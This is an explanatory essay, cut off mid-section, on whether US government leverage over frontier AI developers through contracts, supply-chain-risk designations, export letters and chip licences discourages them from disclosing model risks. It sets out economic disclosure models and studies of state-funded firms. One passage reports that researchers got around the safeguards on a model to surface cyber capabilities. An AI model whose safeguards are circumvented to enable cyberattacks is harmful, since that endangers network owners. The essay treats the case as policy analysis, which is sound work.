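# Does government power over AI developers discourage them from disclosing risks?

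## How governments hold power over AI developers, and what a chilling effect would be

A few companies build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. The leading American companies include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Governments buy from these companies and license the chips that the companies and their partners install abroad. Governments can also shut a company out of public purchasing, and in June 2026 the United States restricted who could use two commercial models. State leverage is a government's ability to harm a company, or withhold benefits from it, through purchasing, licences, permits or exclusion. These companies know more than anyone else about what their models can do, and much of what the public learns about AI risk comes from tests that developers choose to publish. The question is whether state leverage makes them publish less, or say less about how governments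 should regulate them.

Government power could affect three kinds of speech about AI risk. A company may publish a dangerous-capability finding, meaning a test result showing that a model can help cause serious harm, for example in cyberattacks or biological weapons. A company may argue for regulation in testimony, essays or lobbying. An employee may also speak out, with or without the employer's approval. Officials have different ways of putting pressure on each. A purchasing office can penalise an engineer's employer but not the engineer directly, while the office that grants security clearances can penalise the engineer directly. A company can also lobby openly for new laws while withholding its worst test results, so evidence about one kind of speech is weak evidence about the others.

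### Contracts and the conditions attached to them

The simplest way for a government to gain power over AI developers is to buy from them. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, as Reason reported in *Pentagon Awards up to $200 Million to AI Companies*. Anthropic's award was a two-year prototype agreement of a type called an "other transaction", according to the procurement scholar Tillipman (2026) in *Military AI Policy by Contract*. Such agreements fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which gives ordinary federal contracts standard clauses and a route for disputes, so the company has only the protection it negotiated.

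Even when it follows procurement rules, the government has unusual powers as a customer. It can end a contract for its own convenience and order changes unilaterally. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that a defence supplier in a dispute must normally keep working until the dispute is resolved, a duty that commercial contracts seldom contain. Officials also file a performance report on each contractor at least once a year. Later buyers consult these reports, but outsiders cannot obtain them under freedom-of-information law, so a bad report would be a penalty that almost nobody could see. However, a company can still win government contracts after turning down government work. In Trope's example, Google declined to seek follow-on work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage, after more than 3,000 employees protested.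 Over the next three years it won contracts from the Navy, the Air Force and the CIA, among others.

The government can also attach conditions to what it buys. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, limits agencies to language models that satisfy two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". It also calls for contract terms that make a vendor pay for removing its system if the agency terminates the contract over a breach. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went much further in January 2026 with an AI strategy memo that, by Tillipman's account, gave the Pentagon 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This language, also called an "all lawful uses" clause, lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, even if the developer's usage policy forbids it. The memo also steers the department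 towards models without usage-policy constraints on lawful military work. Tillipman reads those constraints as including the filters and refusals built into a model as well as the wording of the contract. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has since drafted a clause that would extend the "any lawful use" requirement to their contracts.

These conditions penalise a developer for restricting use or for the politics of its model's answers, and none mentions publication or lobbying. They are linked to disclosure indirectly, because a developer that publishes evidence that its model makes dangerous mistakes in a military task is also making the case for refusing that task.

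How much pressure the conditions put on a developer depends on whether the government has other suppliers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to expect at least one rival, presumably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. When a willing substitute exists, the government can make a stronger threat than the size of the contract would suggest. The government can also depend on the developer. Tillipman cites Washington Post reporting that commanders had come to rely on Anthropic's model Claude so heavily that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

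### Exclusion, compulsion and secrecy

When the government cancels a contract, the company loses one customer, but a supply-chain-risk designation also affects other companies' contracts. This formal finding lets the government keep a supplier's products out of its systems and out of its contractors' work on them. The Pentagon's power to do this comes from 10 U.S.C. § 3252, and 41 U.S.C. § 4713 provides another route. *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, by the lawyers Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026), explains that § 3252 requires a specific finding that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system in order to spy on it or disrupt it. Officials had previously used the provision against foreign firms such as Kaspersky and Huawei, and its use against Anthropic in February 2026 appeared to be the first against an American company.

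The statute covers only products bound for Pentagon systems, but Mortlock and colleagues warned that officials could informally enforce a much wider boycott. They advised companies to weigh the reputational and business risks before even entering negotiations with the administration. This advice concerns whether to become a contractor, not what to publish. But if companies follow it, those still seeking government contracts will be the ones least likely to challenge the administration, which complicates any later comparison between contractors and other companies.

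The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders for national defence. Mortlock and colleagues note that in theory it could force a developer to supply a model on the government's terms, and that officials had threatened to use it. No court has ruled on whether the Act lets the government make a developer remove safeguards. The president can also use the Act to require information from companies. In 2023, President Biden issued an order under it that required developers to report large training runs and safety-test results to the government. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025.

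Security clearances give the government power over individual employees. Staff cannot do classified work without one, and the company needs a clearance for its premises. The executive branch grants and revokes clearances, and the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to one, which leaves judges little room to second-guess a refusal. Some AI staff need a clearance to do their jobs. OpenAI, for example, has said that cleared personnel help it oversee the Pentagon's use of its models. An employee in that position who criticises the Pentagon risks losing the clearance and, with it, the job.

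Classification would be the broadest restriction on what AI developers could disclose. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons design is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that a similar law for AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", a ban on speech before it happens, which American courts presume unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The paper adds that commercial research may receive weaker protection than academic work.

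The United States has no such scheme for AI research, but it has introduced a narrower form of secrecy. Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026 and printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and agencies share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". A company that learned from a classified assessment that its model could break into protected networks would not be free to publish the result, even though this is the kind of finding the public would most want to hear about.

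### Chips, data centres and power

Training and running frontier models takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and the US government controls where those chips may go. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security makes these decisions under the Export Administration Regulations. A developer that trains its models inside the United States on chips it bought there needs no export licence, but the controls can still affect it through data centres abroad and the chipmakers and cloud companies it depends on.

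Officials have gained discretion in some areas and written stricter rules in others. A January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), moved certain chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The outcome of case-by-case review is less predictable, so an applicant has something to gain from being in officials' favour.

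Most of the rules in force in December 2026 come from an interim final rule that took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the chips are for a qualifying user headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the transaction. The rule also restores earlier licence requirements for three broader groups of countries. Whatever the destination, exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that rents significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, or in Macau.

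"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's operating speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2022, rates about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, a small cluster by the standards of frontier training.

The exclusion removes much of the effect on American developers in Malaysia or Brazil, but the Persian Gulf is different because the restored requirements cover a country group that includes the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that it would build a large computing campus in Abu Dhabi with local and American partners. Such a project depends on the US government continuing to approve chip shipments.

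Companies also face pressure over what they did before the rule. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to the restricted companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier deployments contestable. Before the rule, export controls did not bar data centres from providing remote access to customers in places where exporting the chips themselves would need a licence, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. An operator that relied on the earlier controls now has a reason to stay on good terms with the licensing office, and so does a developer that rents computing power from that operator.

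It has become less clear which government office makes the decisions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with directing and writing the rule. A company worried about giving offence would have to consider several offices.

The federal government has less leverage over data centres at home. A July 2025 executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, directs agencies to open federal land to data centres and to speed up environmental review for large projects. Officials choose among applicants for these sites, so they have real discretion there. But most American data centres stand on private land, and state regulators and local authorities control much of what they need, including zoning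 and retail electricity supply. Federal agencies can hold up projects that need a federal permit, but they have much less power over other projects.

### Orders on the models themselves

The government's strongest power over AI developers in 2026 came from export law, which was not written with AI models in mind. The Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once, without public notice or comment. The Bureau had earlier used such letters to block chip sales to China, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent one to Anthropic. It required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could access two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice,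 so it switched both models off for everyone.

Commerce had very wide discretion. Lutnick's letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", the Miami Herald reported. Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law required no such review, according to S&P Global (2026). Commerce relaxed the controls on June 30, after what Lutnick described as two weeks of work with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune reported (Bove, 2026).

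Lawyers disagree about whether the letter was lawful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for it, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation aimed at diversion to foreign military intelligence. The law firm found that Commerce had never before treated a model itself as a controlled item, and that the letter departed from three advisory opinions in which Commerce had treated remote use of software as not an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog adds that the letter named the models without identifying which controlled items their outputs would amount to. Rozenshtein was more sympathetic and called the framework "at least" facially plausible. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada has sued. Until a court rules, developers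 have to plan for the possibility that Commerce will send another such letter.

A report from an American company, reportedly Amazon, prompted the letter. The company had told senior officials that researchers could get around the safeguards on Fable 5. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the result as a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. On either account, a report of dangerous capability led to the loss of a product. A developer could reasonably conclude that it should keep such findings to itself or, just as reasonably, that it should find the flaw, fix it and report it before a competitor or investor does. The episode alone does not show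 which conclusion companies drew.

There are also less drastic controls on release than the letter. Under Executive Order 14409, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that its provisions on model release do not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance for developing or releasing models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise describes oversight that stops short of formal licensing.

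In practice, the arrangement has looked less voluntary. In late June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. By mid-July the administration was approving the lists of companies with early access to restricted Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to CNBC sources cited by Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary. Officials completed the testing framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in the title of an October article, which begins *The Many Open Questions*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force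 Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, reports that on December 3 the chairs of the administration's AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four goals of a nonbinding accord, including hiring external safety auditors by the end of the month.

A company has more reason to comply with a request when the official making it could also send an export letter. Because the framework is unpublished, the company also cannot check what it may safely refuse. Under this arrangement, companies disclose risks privately to the state, so an agency learns of dangers that the public may not hear about.

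All of this concerns the release and use of finished models. No major government licenses training runs, though the European Union makes developers notify regulators of very large models and China vets generative AI services before their public launch. The American order disclaims any power to license training. Mark and Scher argue that Congress would have to pass new legislation to create an American approval system.

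### Which levers could matter most

The Pentagon awards attracted a lot of attention for their size. A $200 million ceiling over two years averages at most $100 million a year. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the company's annualised revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion, so the award is worth less than 0.5 percent of that. Anthropic announced annualised revenue of $14 billion in February 2026, which puts its share at about 0.7 percent. Both companies have grown since then, so the shares are now lower. Google's parent, Alphabet, had more than $400 billion in revenue in 2025, and the award is less than 0.03 percent of that.

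The exception is xAI. Bloomberg reported revenue of about $107 million for its third quarter of 2025. At that pace, $100 million a year would have equalled almost a quarter of its revenue. In February 2026 xAI became part of SpaceX, which has large launch contracts with NASA and the Pentagon, so the federal government's power over xAI now comes mainly from those contracts.

These shares leave out work for other agencies and sales through intermediaries such as the contractor Palantir, whose Maven system provides Claude on classified networks. Developers' total income from government is therefore larger than the headline awards. Even if it were several times larger, it would still be a small part of revenue at the three biggest developers.

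An order against a model could cost a developer more than losing a Pentagon contract. If a company with $14 billion in annual revenue earns half of it from its newest models, losing them for 18 days, the length of the June restriction, would cost up to $345 million if customers did not fall back on older versions. That is well over the two-year Pentagon ceiling. Chip licences act more slowly but can determine a company's computing capacity for years. Exclusion falls somewhere between these measures and the loss of a contract, depending on how many private customers also sell to the government and how nervous they are. On these numbers, a developer concerned about money has little reason to fear losing its contract but good reason to fear an export letter.

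### Why a chilling effect is hard to observe

A chilling effect occurs when someone withholds lawful speech or disclosure for fear of a penalty. The government need not punish anyone, or even intend to, as long as a company believes it might. The term does not cover a developer that withholds a classified result to obey the law, or one that drops its support for a bill because officials persuaded it on the merits. A report that is published late, or without its worst findings, counts if fear of a penalty is the reason.

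American courts have long been wary of such claims. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), a challenge to the Army's surveillance of civilian political activity, the Supreme Court held that a "subjective chill" was not enough to sustain a lawsuit without some specific harm or threat of it. Researchers face a similar difficulty. For a given kind of finding, the size of the effect is

*chill = P(publish, without leverage) − P(publish, with leverage)*

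where P is the probability that a developer publishes a finding it already has. A developer is only ever in one of the two situations at a time. Worse, outsiders see publications and not findings. Suppose that a company publishes eight dangerous-capability findings in a year. If it made ten, it is admirably open, and if it made forty, it is hiding most of them. The public record is the same eight reports either way. A missing publication leaves no trace unless someone leaks it or a court orders the company to hand over its files.

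Companies also have other reasons not to disclose risks. A frightening result may put off customers or show rivals what is possible. A precise account of how a model helped build a weapon could serve as instructions. A plaintiff can use a published report to prove that the company knew about a danger. These pressures tend to grow with the seriousness of the finding, and so does the government's interest. So researchers would learn almost nothing about the government's role from seeing that developers published mild findings and withheld severe ones.

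Comparing how much contractors and non-contractors disclose does not show whether government power discourages disclosure. Companies choose whether to sell to the government, and outspoken ones may choose not to. Causation can also run the other way, because officials may turn against a company for speaking out.

A convincing test for a chilling effect would start with a sudden change in the government's leverage over a company, unrelated to anything the company had found or said. It would compare how often the company published two kinds of finding before and after the change. One kind would embarrass the government, such as evidence that a model in military use fails at its task. The other would be just as dangerous and commercially costly, but of no particular interest to officials. If publication of the embarrassing findings fell while publication of the others held steady, commercial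 caution, security and liability could not easily explain the difference. A second company outside the government's reach would help rule out industry-wide changes, but such a company may not exist. Every frontier developer could read about the June letter, and Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported concern among developers and customers well beyond Anthropic. If fear spread to the second company, the measured difference between the two would shrink even though the chilling effect had grown.

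Arguments for regulation are easier to study, because a policy position contains no dangerous technical details and a researcher can compare what a company said about similar bills in different years. Commercial motives could still explain a change in position, since a new law may burden rivals more or less than the company itself. For employees, a researcher could compare those who hold security clearances with teammates who don't, though the two groups may have differed in temperament before anyone received a clearance.

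We lack a list of what developers found, compiled by someone other than the developers. The National Security Agency's benchmarking process could produce the part of that list that covers cyber capabilities, but it would be classified.

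## When a dependent company should stay silent: economic models of disclosure

Outsiders can draw conclusions from a developer's silence. Economists have worked out what those conclusions should be, mostly by studying sellers of goods and managers of listed companies. Their models show when a company loses more by disclosing than by staying silent, and therefore how government leverage could change its decision.

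### Why silence usually counts against a seller

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that the seller has counted the apples in each box. The seller can leave the label vague but cannot lie, because anyone can count the apples later. If a box has no label, buyers should assume it is empty, since a seller with even three apples would gain by writing "at least three". For the same reason, they should read "at least six" as exactly six. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number, even when it is low.

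Economists call this process unravelling. Smith's Stanford course notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrate it with students' grades. Suppose that grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0 and that only students above 3.8 reveal theirs. The silent students then average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 gains by revealing their grades. Once they do, the average among the silent students falls to 2.45, so those above 2.45 gain by revealing theirs too, and so on down to the bottom.

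Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) extended the argument to anyone trying to persuade a decision-maker, including a regulated company facing its regulator. The regulator should respond with "extreme skepticism" and assume that whatever the company withholds is very unfavourable. This works only if the regulator can detect that the company is withholding something. A government that tests AI models itself may be able to, but the public usually can't.

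If AI developers were in the apple seller's position, the public would hear about nearly every dangerous finding without any law requiring it. But outsiders find safety claims hard to check. Grossman's example is a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, and a developer's claim that its model is "safe" is about as informative. Even when a finding is specific and easy to check, unravelling can stop if the act of publishing it harms the company or if outsiders don't know whether the company has a finding.

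### What a retaliation cost does

Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to the model in 1983. In the simplified version that Smith teaches, a company knows its own quality, *x*, and pays a cost, *c*, if it publishes. Outsiders value a company that publishes at *x* and a silent company at the average quality of all silent companies. The company publishes if *x − c* is at least as much as it would get by staying silent. The cutoff *T*, at which it is indifferent, satisfies

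*T − c = average of x among companies with x ≤ T*

Suppose *x* measures safety and companies are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with 1 the safest. The silent companies then average *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*.

The figures in this and the later examples are invented. If publishing costs a company 0.10 in lost secrets and nervous customers, the 20 percent of companies below 0.20 stay silent. If companies also expect retaliation for publishing to cost them 0.15, the total cost rises to 0.25, the cutoff moves to 0.50, and half of all companies stay silent.

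The cost rose by 0.15, but the silent range grew by 0.30. Half of that growth is the direct effect of the higher cost. The other half comes from feedback, because as better companies go quiet, outsiders judge silence less harshly, which makes it attractive to even better companies. The least safe companies benefit. Outsiders used to value a silent company at 0.10 and now value it at 0.25, because companies with mediocre results have joined those with terrible ones.

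Outsiders in this model judge companies correctly on average, so disclosure moves esteem from one company to another without adding to the total. The industry therefore loses what it spends on publishing. Smith points out that a company would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. Developers might therefore welcome an official request for confidentiality, even if each would have published its good results without one.

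A common criticism of the model, which Smith also mentions, is that it assumes the same cost whatever the company discloses, when officials might punish only findings that alarm or embarrass them. If they impose the 0.15 penalty only on results below 0.20, nothing changes, because those companies were already silent. If they punish results below 0.35, the silent share rises to 35 percent. Punishing results below 0.50 silences half of all companies, as many as punishing every publication would.

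But companies do publish bad news. Smith cites work by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found that voluntary-disclosure models could not explain how often managers issue pessimistic forecasts. Managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear that investors will sue them for keeping quiet. A developer with similar motives might publish a result well below 0.20, but a penalty on bad news could deter it. So the reassuring conclusion about penalties on the very worst results doesn't hold for the most candid companies.

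### When nobody knows whether there is a finding

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argues that managers can withhold information that would be of no use to competitors because some managers have no information and cannot prove it. A company with a bad test result can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for one that never ran the test.

Let *p* be the probability that a company has no finding. With quality again spread evenly from 0 to 1, and no cost of publishing, the cutoff is

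*T = √p / (1 + √p)*

If *p* is 25 percent, companies that have a finding publish it only when it is above one-third. Half of all companies then stay silent. Of these, half have nothing to report and half are hiding a bad result, and outsiders cannot tell which are which. With the earlier costs added, more companies stay silent, because the cutoff rises to 0.44 when publishing costs 0.10 and to 0.63 when retaliation raises the cost to 0.25.

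Smith recommends the cost model when outsiders know that managers have the information, and Dye's model when outsiders can't be sure. AI developers face both situations. Most observers assume that a large developer tests whether its models can carry out cyberattacks. If it publishes nothing about this, it has probably decided that publishing costs too much. Far fewer people would know whether a developer had measured how often its model makes mistakes in military planning.

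Governments can add to this uncertainty. When the National Security Agency assesses a model in secret, the public may not know that a result exists. A company that expects trouble from a bad result may also decide not to run the test. A researcher who studied only whether companies disclose the findings they have would miss this chilling effect.

### Punishing one company as a warning

Companies rarely know how likely retaliation is, so they have to guess from a handful of cases. Suppose a company would gain 15 from publishing a finding and lose 500 if the government retaliated. It models the chance of retaliation with a Beta(1,49) distribution, which is roughly the belief of someone who has seen one punishment in fifty disclosures. The mean is 1/50, or 2 percent, so the expected loss from retaliation is 10, and the company publishes.

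Then officials punish another company for publishing. The first company's belief about its own risk of punishment becomes Beta(2,49), with a mean of 2/51, or about 3.9 percent. The expected cost of publishing rises to 19.6, so the company stays silent, even though it still thinks it probably wouldn't be punished.

| Most the company could lose | Expected cost before the punishment | Expected cost after it | Decision when publishing is worth 15 |
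|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 19.6 | Publishes before, silent after |
| 100 (a contract) | 2 | 3.9 | Publishes both times |

If a company could lose only the contract, officials would have to punish eight companies in a row to silence it. This is another reason to examine export letters more closely than cancelled Pentagon awards.

Companies could also stay silent after the threat has passed. After one punishment, the company with 500 at stake would need to see 16 disclosures go unpunished before it published again. If every company in its position waits for the others to disclose first, none of them will make those 16 disclosures.

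One punishment changes a company's decision less when the company has more past cases to judge from. A company that had seen ten punishments in 500 disclosures would also start with a 2 percent estimate of the chance of punishment, but one more punishment would raise its expected cost only to about 11, and it would still publish. A single punishment therefore has the most effect when officials have just begun to use a power, as they had in 2026 with supply-chain-risk designations of American companies and export letters for AI models. If the company with less history thinks there is an even chance that officials were punishing something other than publication, its expected cost is 14.8 and it still publishes, but only barely.

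Some evidence suggests that people learn from the punishment of others. Penney (2017), in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, reports "secondary chilling effects", in which internet users held back because people in their social networks had received legal threats or notices. A company with a legal department may react differently from these individuals.

### Reasons to speak, and to whom

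State leverage can also lead developers to disclose. If an agency refuses to buy a model without seeing the test results, a developer that stays silent loses the sale, and Grossman's reasoning applies again. However, the results may not reach the public. A buyer powerful enough to dictate the price can also keep most of the benefit of good news, which gives the supplier less reason to volunteer it.

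A reputation for candour may win contracts. In the example above, if candour brought in further business worth 5, publishing would be worth 20 and the company would publish despite the warning.

A supplier that is hard to replace also has some protection, since officials would hurt their own agencies by cutting it off. If this protection halved the chance of retaliation, the expected cost would fall from 19.6 to 9.8 and the company would publish. But officials who depend on a supplier may try to compel it instead, as they threatened to do with Anthropic.

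A developer can also disclose privately, by giving the finding to a government agency without publishing it. Suppose private disclosure is worth 4 to the company and carries no risk of retaliation. Before the warning, publishing is worth 15 minus an expected loss of 10 from retaliation, or 5, so the company publishes. After the warning, publishing has a negative value, so the company goes to the agency. If private disclosure is worth 6, the company goes to the agency even before the warning. In that case, the 2 percent risk of retaliation is enough to make it disclose privately instead of publishing, though it was too small to make it stay silent.

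Whether the public is worse off depends on what the agency does with the information. It might get the flaw fixed quickly, but it might also have bought the model and prefer that nobody hear about the problem.

### Fear of punishment or pressure to conform

The standard legal theory of why people stay silent resembles the expected-cost calculation. The classic account is Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978). Speakers know that courts and officials make mistakes, so they avoid some lawful speech in case they are wrongly punished for it. Schauer considered wrongly suppressing speech a worse error than wrongly permitting it, and argued that legal rules should lean towards protecting speakers.

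A developer can discount the expected loss if it trusts the courts to protect it, but American case law gives it only limited reason for that trust. The Texas Law Review article *Chill* shows that the Supreme Court has never settled when a chilling effect is enough to bring a lawsuit. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, the Court rejected a suit by lawyers and journalists who had stopped having certain conversations for fear of surveillance. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, it let a political group challenge a law on false campaign statements because the threat of enforcement was credible, even though no enforcement proceedings were pending. A developer with an explicit written threat is closer to the political group, while one that has only noticed what happened to a competitor is closer to the lawyers and journalists.

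Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, argues that when a situation is ambiguous, people look at what others are doing and conform. Penney rejects the idea that fear of legal penalties explains most chilling, because people often know little about the law and seldom calculate their risks. Kaminski and Witnov (2015), in *The Conforming Effect*, use social psychology to make a similar case about surveillance. On this view, pressure changes what people say as well as whether they speak. Helen Norton, in an article whose abstract appears on LexBlog, likewise argues that frightened speakers often express themselves differently. A developer might publish as many safety reports as before but make them blander, and counting the reports would not reveal the change.

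In *Chilling Effects and Unequal Subjects*, Levy (2022) finds Penney's account persuasive and asks how chilling effects differ between people. At an AI company, an engineer on a work visa probably feels more pressure to fit in than a founder does.

Penney's objection is stronger for employees than for companies. A frontier developer pays lawyers to calculate expected costs, which most people don't do, so those costs probably explain a decision to withhold a test report better than conformity does. Conformity may matter more for public positions on regulation, where executives can see what their competitors are saying.

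### Predictions that evidence can test

1. When the state gains leverage over a company, the company's published findings should become more reassuring, because worrying results disappear first. If good and bad results decline equally, general secrecy is a better explanation.
2. Companies should hold back more when they have more to lose and are easier to replace. A company that depends on the government for export approvals should be more cautious than one that only has a modest contract. If contractors are quieter than other companies regardless of what they could lose, the calculation in the worked example is wrong.
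3. After officials punish one company for speaking, companies with similar exposure should publish less even though nobody has threatened them. The first use of a power should have a larger effect than later uses.
4. Companies that were hiding a finding should start talking when outsiders discover the problem. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, reason that managers who had kept quiet will then disclose what they know if the truth is less bad than investors now fear. A researcher could look for test reports that companies release shortly after a leak but that carry earlier dates.
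5. If companies are moving to private disclosure, agencies should receive more reports as publications fall. If both fall, companies are either telling nobody or running fewer tests.
6. Suppose that a court or legislature removes the threat of punishment. If companies were responding to expected costs, those that trust the new protection should soon publish again. If they were conforming, most will wait until a few prominent competitors have gone first.

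## Statistical studies of companies, charities and newspapers paid by the state

Nobody outside an AI company can count the findings it keeps to itself, but several studies have compared the government money other organisations receive with the forecasts companies publish, the lobbying charities do and the space newspapers give to corruption. In most of the American studies, companies and charities that take government money disclose or lobby more than those that don't. In Argentina, newspapers gave corruption less front-page space in months when the government bought more advertising from them.

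### Companies that sell to the US government

Samuels (2018), in *Government procurement and changes in firm transparency*, matched federal contracts from 2000 to 2016 with listed American companies. The sample covers 79,383 company-years, including 23,182 in which the company won a contract. Samuels measured openness mainly by managers' voluntary forecasts of earnings, sales or spending, and by how soon a company announced its annual results. Samuels also used a cruder measure, the share of trading days on which the stock price did not move, which tends to be higher when investors have little information.

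Companies with the largest contracts relative to their sales were about 11 percent more likely to publish a forecast than companies with no contracts. They published about two more forecasts a year (the sample average was 4.8) and announced their results two and a half days sooner.

Companies that disclose more might be better at winning contracts, so Samuels also followed companies before and after their first contract and paired each with a similar company that had none. The new contractors then published more forecasts, on more subjects, than the companies they were paired with. Winning a contract did not measurably change whether a company published forecasts at all.

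In 1970 Congress created the Cost Accounting Standards Board to impose uniform cost accounting on defence contractors, which the industry opposed. As another test, Samuels compared 72 of the Pentagon's 100 largest contractors with 2,832 other companies in the same industries. After 1970 the contractors' share prices moved on about five more days a year, relative to the other companies'.

Samuels's explanation is that federal auditors examine a contractor's cost records and estimates in far more detail than ordinary auditors do, so managers learn more about their own business and have more to publish. The link between contracts and openness was indeed stronger where the contract required more scrutiny, for example because the government was reimbursing the company's costs. Samuels later published an article in *The Accounting Review* with the same conclusion.

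The main threat to this inference is that a contract is good news, and companies like to publish good news. The 1970 comparison avoids this problem, because those companies already had contracts, but it relies entirely on the crude stock-price measure. Secretive companies may also have avoided government work. *Proprietary Information Cost of Contracting with the Government* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that companies became more willing to bid after a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, gave contractors' confidential information better protection from freedom-of-information requests. Samuels's data end before that ruling. If companies with more to hide had been staying away until then, contractors would look more open than other companies even if contracts did not make them more open.

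Investors seem to expect this openness. Esqueda and Ngo found in *Corporate transparency among government suppliers* that markets did not value strategically important suppliers more for being transparent. Such suppliers have less to gain from publishing information than other companies do.

Contractors don't always publish more. *Insider Trading Reforms and Corporate Transparency* (2025) examines the STOCK Act, a 2012 law against officials trading on inside information. It compares companies that drew at least 10 percent of their revenue from government contracts in at least three of the four years before the law with companies that lacked such contracts. After the law, the contractors cut their forecasts of anything other than earnings per share by 8.62 percent, or 0.31 forecasts a year, compared with the other companies. They also began to give ranges instead of precise figures.

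The paper's explanation is that the law disrupted the flow of information from officials to contractors, who then published less because they knew less. On that account, the decline is not a chilling effect, though it looks like one. Another possible explanation is the round of federal spending cuts that began in March 2013, which would have made a contractor's business harder to predict.

None of these studies concerns information that officials would want to suppress. An earnings forecast, for example, would not embarrass the Pentagon. Most of Samuels's contractors also had little government revenue to lose, since the median contractor earned 0.1 percent of its sales from the government and nine in ten earned 5 percent or less. OpenAI's and Anthropic's Pentagon awards, at less than 1 percent of revenue, fall within that range, but Samuels's data include nothing like the export letter of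 June 2026.

Disclosures about corporate diversity programmes are closer to the kind that could provoke officials. Gibson Dunn's *New Executive Order Imposes DEI Certification Requirements on Federal Contractors and Subcontractors* (2026) reports that an executive order of March 2026 told agencies to add a contract clause prohibiting "racially discriminatory DEI activities" and to make contractors certify that they comply. People of Color in Tech reported that the Human Rights Campaign Foundation, an advocacy group, counted a 65 percent fall in Fortune 500 companies' public disclosure of diversity efforts in 2026. Fear of officials could explain much of that fall, but the figure covers the whole Fortune 500, so it does not show whether contractors cut back more than other companies. Companies that ended their programmes would also have had less to disclose.

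### Charities that take government grants

A charity that depends on government grants might avoid criticising the government for fear of losing them, but it might also lobby harder to protect them. Chaves, Stephens and Galaskiewicz (2004), in *Does Government Funding Suppress Nonprofits' Political Activity?*, examined which tendency was stronger.

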